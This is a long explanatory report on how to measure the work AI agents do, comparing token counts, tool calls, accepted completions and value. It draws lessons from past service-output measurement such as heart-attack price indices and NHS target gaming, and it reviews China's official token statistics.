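# Measuring how much work AI agents perform in the economy

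## What agent work is and what a measure of it must do

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, towards a goal. If a chatbot answers a question about a faulty program, a person still has to act on the answer. An agent with access to the program can open the files, change them, run the tests and submit the repair. Companies now give agents this kind of work on a large scale, especially in software.

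There is no agreed unit for how much work agents do. Human work can be measured in hours, which mean much the same across jobs, but an agent's hours mean little because the same agent runs faster on better hardware and can split a job among several copies of itself. Many of the figures in circulation instead count tokens, the fragments of text, each roughly three quarters of a word, by which vendors meter and bill model use. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a platform that connects users to hundreds of models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68-fold. Agents surely did more work at the end of that period than at the start, but we can't tell from the token count whether they did five times as much or 68 times as much.

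### Agents, tokens and tool calls

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that runs a language model through a fixed sequence of steps might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. For counting agents, a looser definition that includes any system with tools that let it act works better. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses this definition, partly because a vendor can see which tools the model uses but little of how its customers have built their systems.

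A tool call is one such use, such as reading a file, editing it, querying a database or sending an email. The model reads the instructions and the history of the job so far, then issues a call. The result becomes part of the history as new text, and the model reads all of it again before the next step. A long job therefore uses far more tokens than the agent writes.

He and colleagues class most tokens as intermediate products, which the process uses up along the way. These include the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, messages between agents and material fetched from outside. Only the final response to the user counts as output. Yet the same survey also calls the token a unit of account that objectively quantifies the complexity of tasks and the productivity of AI. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If most tokens are inputs, counting them is like measuring a steel mill's coal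 consumption, which rises when the mill makes more steel but also when the furnace leaks heat.

The definition of agent work can also change the count a lot. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) counts tokens as agentic only if they belong to a response that ends in a tool call. By that rule, 0.3 percent of tokens were agentic in a month when OpenRouter processed 2.2 trillion. The paper also sorts a sample of requests by type of task. In that sample, agent tasks such as multi-step planning take 33.3 percent of the tokens and coding tasks another 33.2 percent. The 0.3 percent figure and the sample cover different sets of requests, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. But the tool-call rule does miss some agent work, such as the final response in which an agent reports back in ordinary text.

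### Who plans, who executes, who checks

Autonomous work is work that an agent does without a person directing it, and it comes in degrees. Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry later defined levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs everything, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission, for instance before a risky step. An observer can only watch.

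Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a weak one has a great deal if it runs calculations in the background all day unsupervised. Finding out how autonomously people let a model work therefore requires looking at actual use, because test scores do not measure it.

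Even a single level per agent is too coarse for some purposes, because different parties can plan, execute and check the same job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These shares depend on the model's reading of the transcripts and exclude runs that nobody steered interactively, where people presumably make a smaller share of the decisions.

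Checking is harder to observe. A person may approve each action, review only the finished result, or check nothing, and the vendor has no record of reviews done in the customer's office. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of tool calls have a human involved in some way, but this is an upper bound on the involvement visible in its records, because its classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

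### One repair, measured six ways

A hypothetical but ordinary job shows how much the possible measures of agent work differ. A company's software bills some customers twice, and an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the cause. The agent uses 4 million tokens, makes 60 tool calls, runs for 25 minutes and costs $6. A maintainer, the person responsible for that part of the software, reviews the change for half an hour and merges it into the product. Without the agent, an engineer would have needed 3 hours at $80 an hour.

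The engineer also assigns an agent to another bug. This run uses 9 million tokens but doesn't fix the bug, and the engineer discards the result. At the first run's pace and price, it would have made 135 tool calls in 56 minutes and cost 13.50 dollars. Such uneven token use is normal. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found large differences in token use between coding problems and between repeated runs on the same problem.

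| Kind of measure | First run (merged) | Second run (thrown away) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 million tokens | 9 million tokens |
| Activity | 60 tool calls, 25 minutes | 135 tool calls, 56 minutes |
| Completion | 1 accepted completion | 0 |
| Human equivalent | 3 hours, or $240 | 0 hours, if only accepted work counts |
| Revenue | $6 to the vendor | $13.50 to the vendor |
| Value to the user | The worth of correct bills, less $6 and half an hour of review | A loss of $13.50 and of the time it took to see the failure |

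The rows run roughly from what goes into the work to what comes out of it. Revenue is near the output end but behaves like an input measure. Because the vendor bills by the token, the failed run brings in more than twice as much revenue as the successful one. The failed run accounts for 69 percent of the tokens, of the tool calls and of the revenue, but for none of the accepted completions, which are finished tasks whose result passed a check by someone or something other than the agent.

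That count is also flawed because it scores correcting a spelling mistake the same as repairing the billing system. The human-time equivalent, the hours a qualified person would have needed, accounts for the size of each task, but it has to be estimated because no engineer did the job.

Measuring value also requires knowing what the company would have done without the agent. If it would have paid the engineer, and the maintainer's time also costs 80 dollars an hour, the agent saved it 240 dollars less 6 for the run and 40 for the review, or 194 dollars. If it would have left the bug alone, the repair was worth less than 240 dollars to it.

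Good records become scarcer towards the top. The vendor knows the token count exactly, but the merge is recorded in the customer's files, and Anthropic says it cannot see whether people use or discard the code from a session. The three hours are an estimate, and the worth of correct bills is not recorded anywhere. The lower rungs can't reliably stand in for the higher ones, because the two are only loosely related. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that in a week when an engineer made twice as many code submissions as usual, token use was only about a fifth higher.

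### Who needs the figure

Two groups need different information about how much work agents do. Overseers are the regulators, company safety staff and managers who are responsible for what agents do. They want to know how much work goes ahead without a human check, in which parts of the economy, and with what error rate. To them, the half hour of review is the most important fact about the billing repair. Without it, the tokens, the tool calls and the three hours would be the same, but the job would be an unchecked change to what customers pay. The failed run also matters to them, because it took 135 actions inside the company's systems and because an error rate has to count failures as well as successes.

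Forecasters want to project where agent work is heading and what it will do to employment, prices or demand for computing. They can tolerate a consistent error, because a series that misses half of all agent work every year still gives the right growth rate. An overseer can't, because the harm may occur in the missing half. A careful one-off audit of agents in hospitals would serve the overseer well but give the forecaster only one data point, which can't show a trend. Forecasters also want a series that changes before slower statistics such as employment do. Attempts and spending probably change first, so the lower rungs of the ladder have some use despite their faults.

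### Six tests for a measure

The first thing to check in any proposed measure is its coverage, meaning how much of all agent work it includes. A vendor's records cover only its own customers. Surveys reach further, but Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* points out that some workers use AI built into specialised software without knowing it, so they will honestly report that they don't use AI.

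Statistics can easily stop being comparable over time. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau widened its survey question on firms' AI use from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, and the share of firms using AI jumped from 10 to 17 percent. Readers who didn't know the question had changed would have mistaken this for a boom in adoption. Agent statistics can lose comparability even when the wording stays the same, because the activity a label describes can change. For example, one tool call may read a single file, while another may start a script that rewrites a hundred.

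A measure should also respond to quality, and acceptance is an imperfect check on it. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) defines a shipped defect as *d* = *a*(1 − *y*), where *a* is 1 if the employee accepts the agent's result and 0 if not, and *y* is 1 if an outside evaluator finds the result correct and 0 if not. So *d* equals 1 only when someone accepts a wrong result. If the maintainer merges a repair that stops the double billing but silently miscalculates the tax, *a* is 1, *y* is 0, and only the last row of the table changes.

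How to count new work, meaning work by agents that nobody would have paid a person to do, is perhaps the hardest of the six. Suppose the company now has agents recheck 20,000 old invoices every night. A clerk who took two minutes over each would need 667 hours, which at 30 dollars an hour comes to about 20,000 dollars a night, more than any company would pay. Valuing the work at the clerk's price greatly inflates the total, while leaving it out ignores a service that the company does choose to buy. A measure needs a stated rule for such cases, because the choice of rule can change the total by orders of magnitude.

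Timeliness trades off against detail. The 2023 round of the Census Bureau's large annual survey asked about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024. Because AI systems change every few months, figures that arrive two years late are out of date. The Bureau's fortnightly survey covers a period less than a month past, but Goldschlag puts its response rate at only 10 to 15 percent, and about 28 percent of the state-level figures are missing because the Bureau withholds numbers that might expose individual firms.

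The last test is resistance to gaming, and it rests on an observation from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, helped show in 1970 that the amount of money people held was stably related to incomes and interest rates. The Bank drew on this work when it argued for lifting its direct limits on lending, and it preferred broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge. According to *Whither Now?* (Goodhart 1997), the relation for broad money broke down within a couple of years. Banks competed for deposits by raising interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relation held up for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as a gauge.

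Goodhart saw the same pattern abroad, where the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator almost always failed worst. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia, writing that whenever a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

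*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a year of "tokenmaxxing", in which staff ran up their token counts by using more AI. It reports that Amazon then scrapped its usage leaderboard, while Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' AI use. By October, Amazon was urging engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, according to *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

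People can game the higher rungs too. If the target is merged changes, they can split the billing repair into five small merges, and if it is human hours saved, they can report the three-hour job as a six-hour one. The rungs differ in how many people must cooperate. One engineer with an idle agent can inflate a token count, but a false merge also needs a maintainer willing to approve it. The incentive to distort a figure also depends on how it is used. People have little reason to distort a number that only forecasters read, but once a regulator attaches a duty to some level of agent activity, every company just above that level has a reason to report less.

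## What economists learned from measuring the output of services

Economists struggled to find a unit of output for services long before AI agents existed. They can weigh what a steel mill produces, but a law firm sells advice, drafting and argument in a different mix to each client. Counting its contracts treats a two-page lease as equal to a merger agreement, and counting its lawyers' hours measures only what goes into the work. Hospital output is also hard to measure. *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 2001) notes that American doctors can bill for over seven thousand separate services, such as reading an X-ray, while some insurers pay one sum for a whole bypass operation or for all of a patient's care over a period. Patients want these services only as a way to get better.

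### Dividing money by prices

Statisticians get round the problem by dividing an industry's total receipts by a deflator, a price index used to strip out price changes, and calling the result real output. If receipts rise by 10 percent and prices by 4 percent, real output has grown by nearly 6 percent. This works well as long as statisticians know what to price, and for lawyers' services they may not.

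Suppose a law firm bills 5,000 hours at $200 in one year and 5,000 hours at $220 in the next, so its receipts rise from $1 million to $1.1 million. Those hours produce 1,000 standard contracts in the first year and, thanks to better software, 1,250 in the second. If a statistician adjusts receipts for the price of an hour, which rose 10 percent, output appears unchanged. If the statistician instead uses the price of a contract, which fell from $1,000 to $880, output appears to have grown by 25 percent. The hourly method in effect measures lawyers' time, so it can't capture gains from software that helps them work faster.

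Government offices mostly don't sell their services, so they have no sales receipts from which to calculate output. National accountants traditionally used the volume of inputs, mainly staff, as the volume of output. In *How to Measure Government Productivity*, ab Iorwerth (2006) points out that this convention imposed zero productivity growth on the whole government sector. Productivity is output divided by inputs, and the convention makes the two equal.

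Suppose ten clerks at a licensing office decide 10,000 applications in a year, and the next year eight clerks on the same pay decide 12,000. Under the convention of measuring output by its cost, the office's output has fallen by a fifth and its productivity is unchanged. If we count decisions, output has risen by 20 percent and productivity by 50 percent. The convention therefore can't show whether a public service is getting better at its job. It did have some justification, since costs were the only money figures available and a bare count ignores whether the decisions were right.

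### Are services stagnant, or only badly measured?

William Baumol made the classic argument that productivity in services really does lag. His 1967 article *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* divides the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps growing, and a stagnant one, where it doesn't. A half-hour horn quintet always takes two and a half hours of players' labour, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. If productivity and wages in the progressive sector both grow at a rate *r*, the labour cost of a car stays the same while the labour cost of a concert grows in proportion to e^(*rt*), where *t* is the number of years. At 3 percent a year, the concert's labour cost doubles relative to the car's about every 23 years. If people go on consuming the two in the same proportions, an ever larger share of the workforce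 has to move into the stagnant sector, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero.

Zvi Griliches observed in his introduction to *Output Measurement in the Service Sectors*, a volume he edited in 1992, that in many services it isn't clear what the customer is buying or what the payment covers. Two years later, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, he imagined a scale of measurability with wheat at one end and lawyers' services at the other. About half of the American economy was reasonably measurable just after the Second World War, but less than a third was by 1990. Productivity growth could therefore appear to slow simply because more of the economy consisted of work that statisticians measure badly.

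In *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector* (2004), Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth used better industry data, including newer price indices for services, and found that after 1995 labour productivity had grown at least as fast in services as in the production of goods. They had declared "Baumol's disease" cured in an article the year before. Baumol's arithmetic still holds for the quintet, but their finding weakened the case for treating whole industries like quintets. It is harder to say how much of the earlier stagnation was real, because service firms were also buying many computers in the 1990s, which may have raised their productivity.

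The productivity figures for health care remained suspect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity in hospitals and nursing homes, measured against all their inputs, fell by 0.3 percent a year from 2001 to 2014. *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dauda, Dunn and Hall, 2020) points out that medicine was improving over those years and that official price statistics didn't reflect the improvement. It adds that this could reverse Baumol's explanation, since people may spend more on health care because a given improvement in health has become cheaper.

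### Pricing survival instead of hospital days

The best-known attempt to correct a service price index is *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 1998), which studied heart attacks. It compared an index of the price of medical services with an index of the cost of the result. The researchers chose heart attacks because an attack has a clear beginning and because survival, the outcome, is fairly easy to observe and matters greatly to people.

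For the working-paper version, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1996) obtained a large teaching hospital's records of every item billed to heart attack patients between 1983 and 1994, covering roughly 300 patients a year. They also linked claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for the elderly, to death records. These claims covered about 230,000 heart attacks a year from 1984 to 1991. The researchers calculated the price of treatment in several ways, subtracting general inflation each time.

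| What the index follows | Change per year above general inflation |
|---|---|
| List prices of fixed items, such as a day in a hospital room (the official method) | +3.3 percent |
| The average patient's bill, keeping the 1983 mix of services | +2.8 percent |
| The average patient's bill, updating the mix every year | +0.7 percent |
| Whole treatments, such as a bypass operation (Medicare patients) | +0.6 percent |
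| The result: longer life, less what it cost (Medicare patients) | −1.1 percent |

Most of the drop between the second and third rows comes from shorter hospital stays. The price of a room rose by 60 percent between 1983 and 1994, but the average stay became 36 percent shorter, and an index that assumes stays are as long as they were in 1983 does not capture the saving. Token prices could mislead in the same way if agents come to need fewer tokens for the same job.

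The last row is calculated differently. The index is 1 − *C*/*Y*, where *C* is the value of the extra life that patients gain minus the extra spending on their treatment, and *Y* is the cost of a patient's remaining life in the base year. Between 1984 and 1991, life expectancy after a heart attack rose from 5 years and 2 months to 5 years and 10 months, while spending in the year after the attack rose by $3,600. Cutler and colleagues valued a year of life at $25,000, net of ordinary living costs, and discounted future years. This made *C* about $11,000 per patient. They put *Y* at about $110,000, so the index fell by about 9 percent.

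The answer depends on the value placed on a year of life. At $10,000 a year the index hardly changes, and at $50,000 it falls by about 3 percent a year. It also assumes that medical treatment caused the whole gain, though some patients may have lived longer because they smoked less or ate better. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the changes for elderly people in general, whose life expectancy rose by four months. That cut the net gain to about $5,000, but the price still fell. Later evidence from clinical trials, which Cutler and colleagues summarise in their 2001 chapter, suggests that better treatment explains about 60 percent of the fall in deaths within thirty days of an attack between 1975 and 1995. Wider use of aspirin alone explains more than a quarter, though an index that weighted treatments by their cost would have given aspirin almost no weight.

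Dauda and colleagues repeated the exercise for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in the years 2001 to 2014. They found that the quality-adjusted price fell by 7.4 percent a year relative to general inflation if a year of life is worth $100,000, and by 3.1 percent if it is worth $50,000. Much of the difference from the earlier result comes from what the gain is divided by. Cutler and colleagues divided it by the cost of a patient's whole remaining life, which measures how much cheaper life has become for the patient. Dauda and colleagues divided it by spending on the treatment alone, which measures how much cheaper the treatment has become. Both methods are valid, but they give very different results. If we divide the earlier $11,000 gain by the $11,500 that Medicare paid for an average heart attack in 1984, the price of treatment falls by about 96 percent in seven years instead of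 9 percent.

When Dauda and colleagues applied their more cautious estimate to hospitals as a whole, the official productivity decline of 0.3 percent a year became growth of 2.8 percent. They acknowledge the strong assumption that three medical conditions can represent everything hospitals do. Still, whether the official figure shows growth or decline depends on what statisticians choose to price. The usual alternative, a hedonic index, infers the value of a product's features from what buyers pay for them. It is unreliable here because insured patients don't pay the full price.

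### Counting what public services deliver

Public services have no market price to correct, so British statisticians started from quantities. In 1998, according to ab Iorwerth, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, began introducing measures of government output that didn't rely on inputs. In December 2003 the National Statistician, Len Cook, asked the Oxford economist Tony Atkinson to review the work. *The Atkinson review* (Atkinson 2005) set out principles for it and made specific proposals for health, education, public order and social protection.

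Under this approach, statisticians count each kind of activity, such as a hospital operation or a year of schooling, weight it by its unit cost, and add up the results. They then adjust for quality. Suppose that wrong decisions in the licensing office rose from 2 to 10 percent of the total when the eight clerks took over. If we count only correct decisions, output grew by 10 percent, from 9,800 in the first year to 10,800 in the second, and productivity grew by about 38 percent. The quality adjustment reduces the measured productivity gain, but the old convention would have recorded no gain at all. The ONS estimated in *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) that its improvements had added 5.1 percentage points to the cumulative growth of government output between 1995 and 2005.

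But weighting by cost can bring the old problem back. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients at £10,000 each. A year later it operates on 50 and gives the other 50 a drug that costs £1,000 per patient and works just as well. Its cost-weighted output falls from £1 million to £550,000, although as many patients recover as before. Spending also falls by 45 percent, so measured productivity growth is zero again.

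In 2023 the government commissioned a new review, led by Ian Diamond, then the National Statistician. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) keeps Atkinson's principles. But it accepts that cost is sometimes a poor weight, and it allows other weights where statisticians can make a clear case that they better reflect the value of the service. Public services account for around 20 percent of the UK's GDP. According to *Public Service Productivity, UK*, the Office for National Statistics distinguishes ten service areas, from healthcare to defence and tax administration, and now publishes quarterly estimates. It has gone furthest with direct measurement in healthcare and education. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note that statisticians still often value public output at the cost of its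 inputs, and they expect this to understate the benefits when public services adopt AI.

### How English hospitals met their targets

Counting outputs for statistics is different from rewarding people for the count. From 2001 the Department of Health in England published yearly star ratings of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other parts of the National Health Service. Each rating summarised performance against about 50 kinds of targets, and managers of low-rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected the evidence on what happened next.

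Reported performance improved sharply. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some trusts managed only 40 percent, but by the end of 2002–03 even the worst reached nearly 70. Inspectors then found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses normally tails off unevenly as the minutes pass, but the altered records showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had recorded slightly slower responses as within the limit. The definitions were also loose. Trusts disagreed about when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 to over 50 percent.

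Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Hospitals also drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when their performance was measured. Under another target, emergency patients had to get a hospital bed within 12 hours, and staff sometimes met it by putting a patient's trolley in a hallway and calling it a bed. By 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, compared with 77 percent in a survey of patients.

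Auditors found that nine trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes came from junior staff following incorrect procedures, and some looked deliberate. In the most disturbing case, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The hospital falsified no records, so an audit of new patients' waiting times would have found no errors.

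Some of the improvement was real. In March 2003 virtually no patient in England had waited more than twelve months for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Patients were also more satisfied when emergency departments dealt with them faster. But Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because trusts supplied much of the data themselves and nobody audited it systematically, a gap they call the "audit hole". Most evidence of gaming came out by chance, through particular inquiries. They recommend auditing the data properly, making the checks partly random so that managers can't prepare for them, and sending people to look at hospitals in person.

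### From hospitals to agents

Coyle and Poquiz draw on this history when they ask what official statistics would need to record as AI spreads. They want statistics to follow tasks and outcomes in more detail. To illustrate a task-based approach, they describe a news organisation that uses AI to draft routine articles and keeps a smaller team of editors to check them. Occupational statistics would show fewer journalists and editors, but not that the remaining staff now do a different job. To see that, statisticians would have to ask workers which tasks they do, how long each takes and which tools they use. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam, when tables of what industries buy and sell would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved into factories.

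An outcome-based approach measures a service by what it achieves, as the heart-attack index does. Performance benchmarks and customer ratings have been suggested as possible evidence for adjusting measures of AI services for quality. For the billing repair, a task-based record would show that an agent wrote the fix and a maintainer spent half an hour checking it, while an outcome measure would show whether customers' bills were still right three months later.

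They list the "agentic workforce" among the new measurement problems and expect software spending to give only some indication of its growth. They suggest also using surveys of how people use their time and technology, and business registers specific to AI. These would help to show where firms use agents and what happens to the people around them. They would not measure how much work agents do, because time-use surveys cover people, and an agent's hours would be little guide to its work anyway.

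Agent work is easier to itemise than medical treatment, because software logs it in great detail. Cutler and colleagues could itemise treatment at only one hospital, because the Medicare records reliably covered little beyond major procedures and days in hospital. An AI vendor can record every tool call in every session. But the heart-attack index also needed death records, which the Social Security Administration kept for its own purposes and no hospital had an interest in altering. Agent work in general has no such independent record of outcomes. The company knows whether its bills are correct, but it has no duty to tell a statistician, and any figure it or the vendor publishes comes from an interested party, as the English waiting times did. Detailed logs would at least make Bevan and Hood's random checks much cheaper, since an auditor could draw a thousand jobs at random and examine what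 the agent did in each.

The near-zero cost of producing more is a bigger break with the past. Coyle and Poquiz argue that it undermines the practice of valuing creative work, such as software or advertising, at what it cost to make. The billing repair has the same problem. An engineer would have cost $240, while the agent's run and the maintainer's review together cost $46. If we measure output by the cost of inputs, giving the job to an agent reduces output by 81 percent, although the customers get the same correct bills, and the failed run adds $13.50 of output. Counting repairs and weighting them by cost has the same fault here as it did for the surgery and the drug. The weights have to come from another source, such as the price of the job when people did it or an estimate of its value to the customer.

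Because agents cost little to run, the number of tasks they complete can also grow without a real need behind it. The number of heart attacks that hospitals treat is limited by how many people have them. But a company can have its agents recheck 20,000 old invoices tonight and 200,000 tomorrow for little extra money, and a statistician who counts completed checks would record a tenfold increase in output even if the additional 180,000 checks found nothing.

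## Counting tokens

Vendors count tokens because they sell them. The count is exact and includes failed jobs as well as successful ones, and governments and companies have begun to cite it as a measure of how much work AI does. But most of the tokens counted for an agent come from text the model has already read.

### How a run builds up its count

Because a language model keeps no memory of its previous call, the harness, the software that runs the agent, has to send it the whole history again at every step. If the history starts at *S* tokens and each step adds *g* more, then *n* calls to the model send it

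*nS* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

The billing repair took 60 tool calls, so the model ran 61 times, counting its final report. Suppose the history starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 at each step, of which the agent writes 300 and its tools return 1,200. By the formula, the model read 3,965,000 tokens, but only 110,000 of them were new, and the other 97 percent were repeats. The agent wrote about 18,000 tokens, which is less than half a percent of the number read.

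On the same pattern, the failed run with its 135 tool calls would have used 16.5 million tokens. It could have stayed at 9 million only if the harness shortened the history, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it is common in long jobs. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, from one week in June 2026. Compaction occurred in only 7.8 percent of sessions but affected 44 percent of all tokens, and it typically removed over 70 percent of the history.

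The Copilot records match the arithmetic well. In an average turn, which runs from a user's request until the agent hands back control, the agent called the model 6.6 times. It sent 582,500 tokens of input and produced 4,000 tokens of output. Of the input tokens, 545,300 came from a cache of text that the vendor's computers had already processed. Users started only 13 percent of the calls to the model, and the agents' own loops triggered the rest. University of Washington's *TraceLab* (2026), a smaller collection of about 4,300 sessions with coding agents, shows nearly the same pattern, with 88 percent of model calls responding to a tool.

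Vendors charge very different prices for these four kinds of token. Output costs the most, because the model generates it one token at a time. Fresh input costs less, and a token read from the cache costs a small fraction of either. Some vendors also charge for writing text into the cache. Even so, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads made up the largest part of both the token count and the bill, because there were so many of them. A plain total adds all four kinds together, so a token the agent reads for the fiftieth time counts as much as a token of the finished repair.

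### Why two counts are rarely comparable

Published token counts don't all include the same kinds of token. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* includes cached tokens when it calculates costs but leaves them out of the token counts it reports. Its averages on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, are between 9,000 and 21,000 tokens per task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* includes cached tokens, and on the same benchmark the average difference between two models can exceed 1.5 million tokens. The two papers also tested different agents, but the difference in counting cached tokens must explain much of the gap. The Copilot records leave out reasoning tokens, which a model writes for itself before it answers. The total for that dataset is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues give 95 trillion tokens in their abstract and about 45 trillion in their table.

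Models also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat "overbilled" as a single token while another splits it into "over", "bill" and "ed", so the same invoice can have different token counts. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of a word in ordinary English, but this estimate is less accurate for program code and many other languages.

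Models also differ in how much they read and write to do the same job. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Harder problems don't explain the difference, because the models' ranking by token use hardly changed on the 230 tasks that every model solved or on the 100 that every model failed. The models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and about half of these actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

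Trends in token counts are hard to interpret because companies keep changing models. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, report from Microsoft's own data that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task. They try to offset this with a harness that uses fewer tokens, so a change in the harness can lower the count. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a study at the software company JetBrains, found that engineers used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of code submissions in weeks when they used a newly released model. A company that switched to such a model could report 45 percent growth in "AI work" without producing more.

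### Tokens as a national statistic

China uses token counts as an official economic indicator. In March 2026, Liu Liehong, head of its National Data Administration, gave "token" an official Chinese translation, *ciyuan*. He called tokens the "value anchor" of the intelligent era and a "settlement unit" between the supply of technology and commercial demand, according to 网易's *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026).

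| Date | Tokens per day in China |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| Early 2025 | just over 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion |

The first four figures come from the National Data Administration, and Fujian government (2026) reports the three from 2025 and 2026. The latest figure appears in TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) and originally comes from the state broadcaster. The Chinese newspaper report, 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, gives no definition and doesn't name the body that counted the tokens.

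The definition matters because the count rose by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and then by a factor of about 3.6 in the second. Usage may have accelerated, or the June figure may cover more companies or more kinds of token than the March one. No regularly published data would show which explanation is right. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that in October a Tencent executive put the July figure at over 500 trillion. 央广网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) shows that organisers of the World Internet Conference were still presenting the March number in November.

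Even a consistent series would overstate the growth of useful work if people were moving from chatbots to agents. Industry representatives quoted by TechNode say that agents' repeated retrieval and reading is driving up demand. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that an agentic coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. If users handed one in every hundred such conversations to an agent and changed nothing else, total token use would rise about thirteenfold. The agents would do more work than the chatbots did, but we couldn't tell how much more from the increase in tokens.

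Yicai Global's *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (2026) reports that Liu Liehong took the rise to show that China's AI sector had become much more competitive. "Settlement unit" is a fair description, since customers do pay by the token, but inferring value or competitiveness from token counts requires evidence about what the tokens produced. His agency seems to recognize part of this problem. In a speech on 20 November 2026, he promised better standards for metering and billing tokens and for testing their quality, as 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026) reports.

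Token counts are also used to compare countries. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) puts Chinese models at 165.94 trillion tokens in the last full week of November and American models at 13.94 trillion, the 31st consecutive week in which China led. Eighteen weeks earlier, Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reported the 13th week of that streak using OpenRouter data, so the November figures almost certainly come from OpenRouter too.

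OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. The Copilot sample alone, from one American product in one week of June, contains at least three times as many tokens as OpenRouter recorded for all American models in that November week. Part of the Chinese lead may also come from Chinese models using more tokens for the same work. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that models with downloadable weights, a group that includes many leading Chinese ones, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models. It tested older models, but even dividing the Chinese total by four would leave a threefold lead on OpenRouter. Although this lead is good evidence of which models OpenRouter's customers choose, it is weak evidence that Chinese models do more work than American ones.

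### What the tokens of 404 engineers produced

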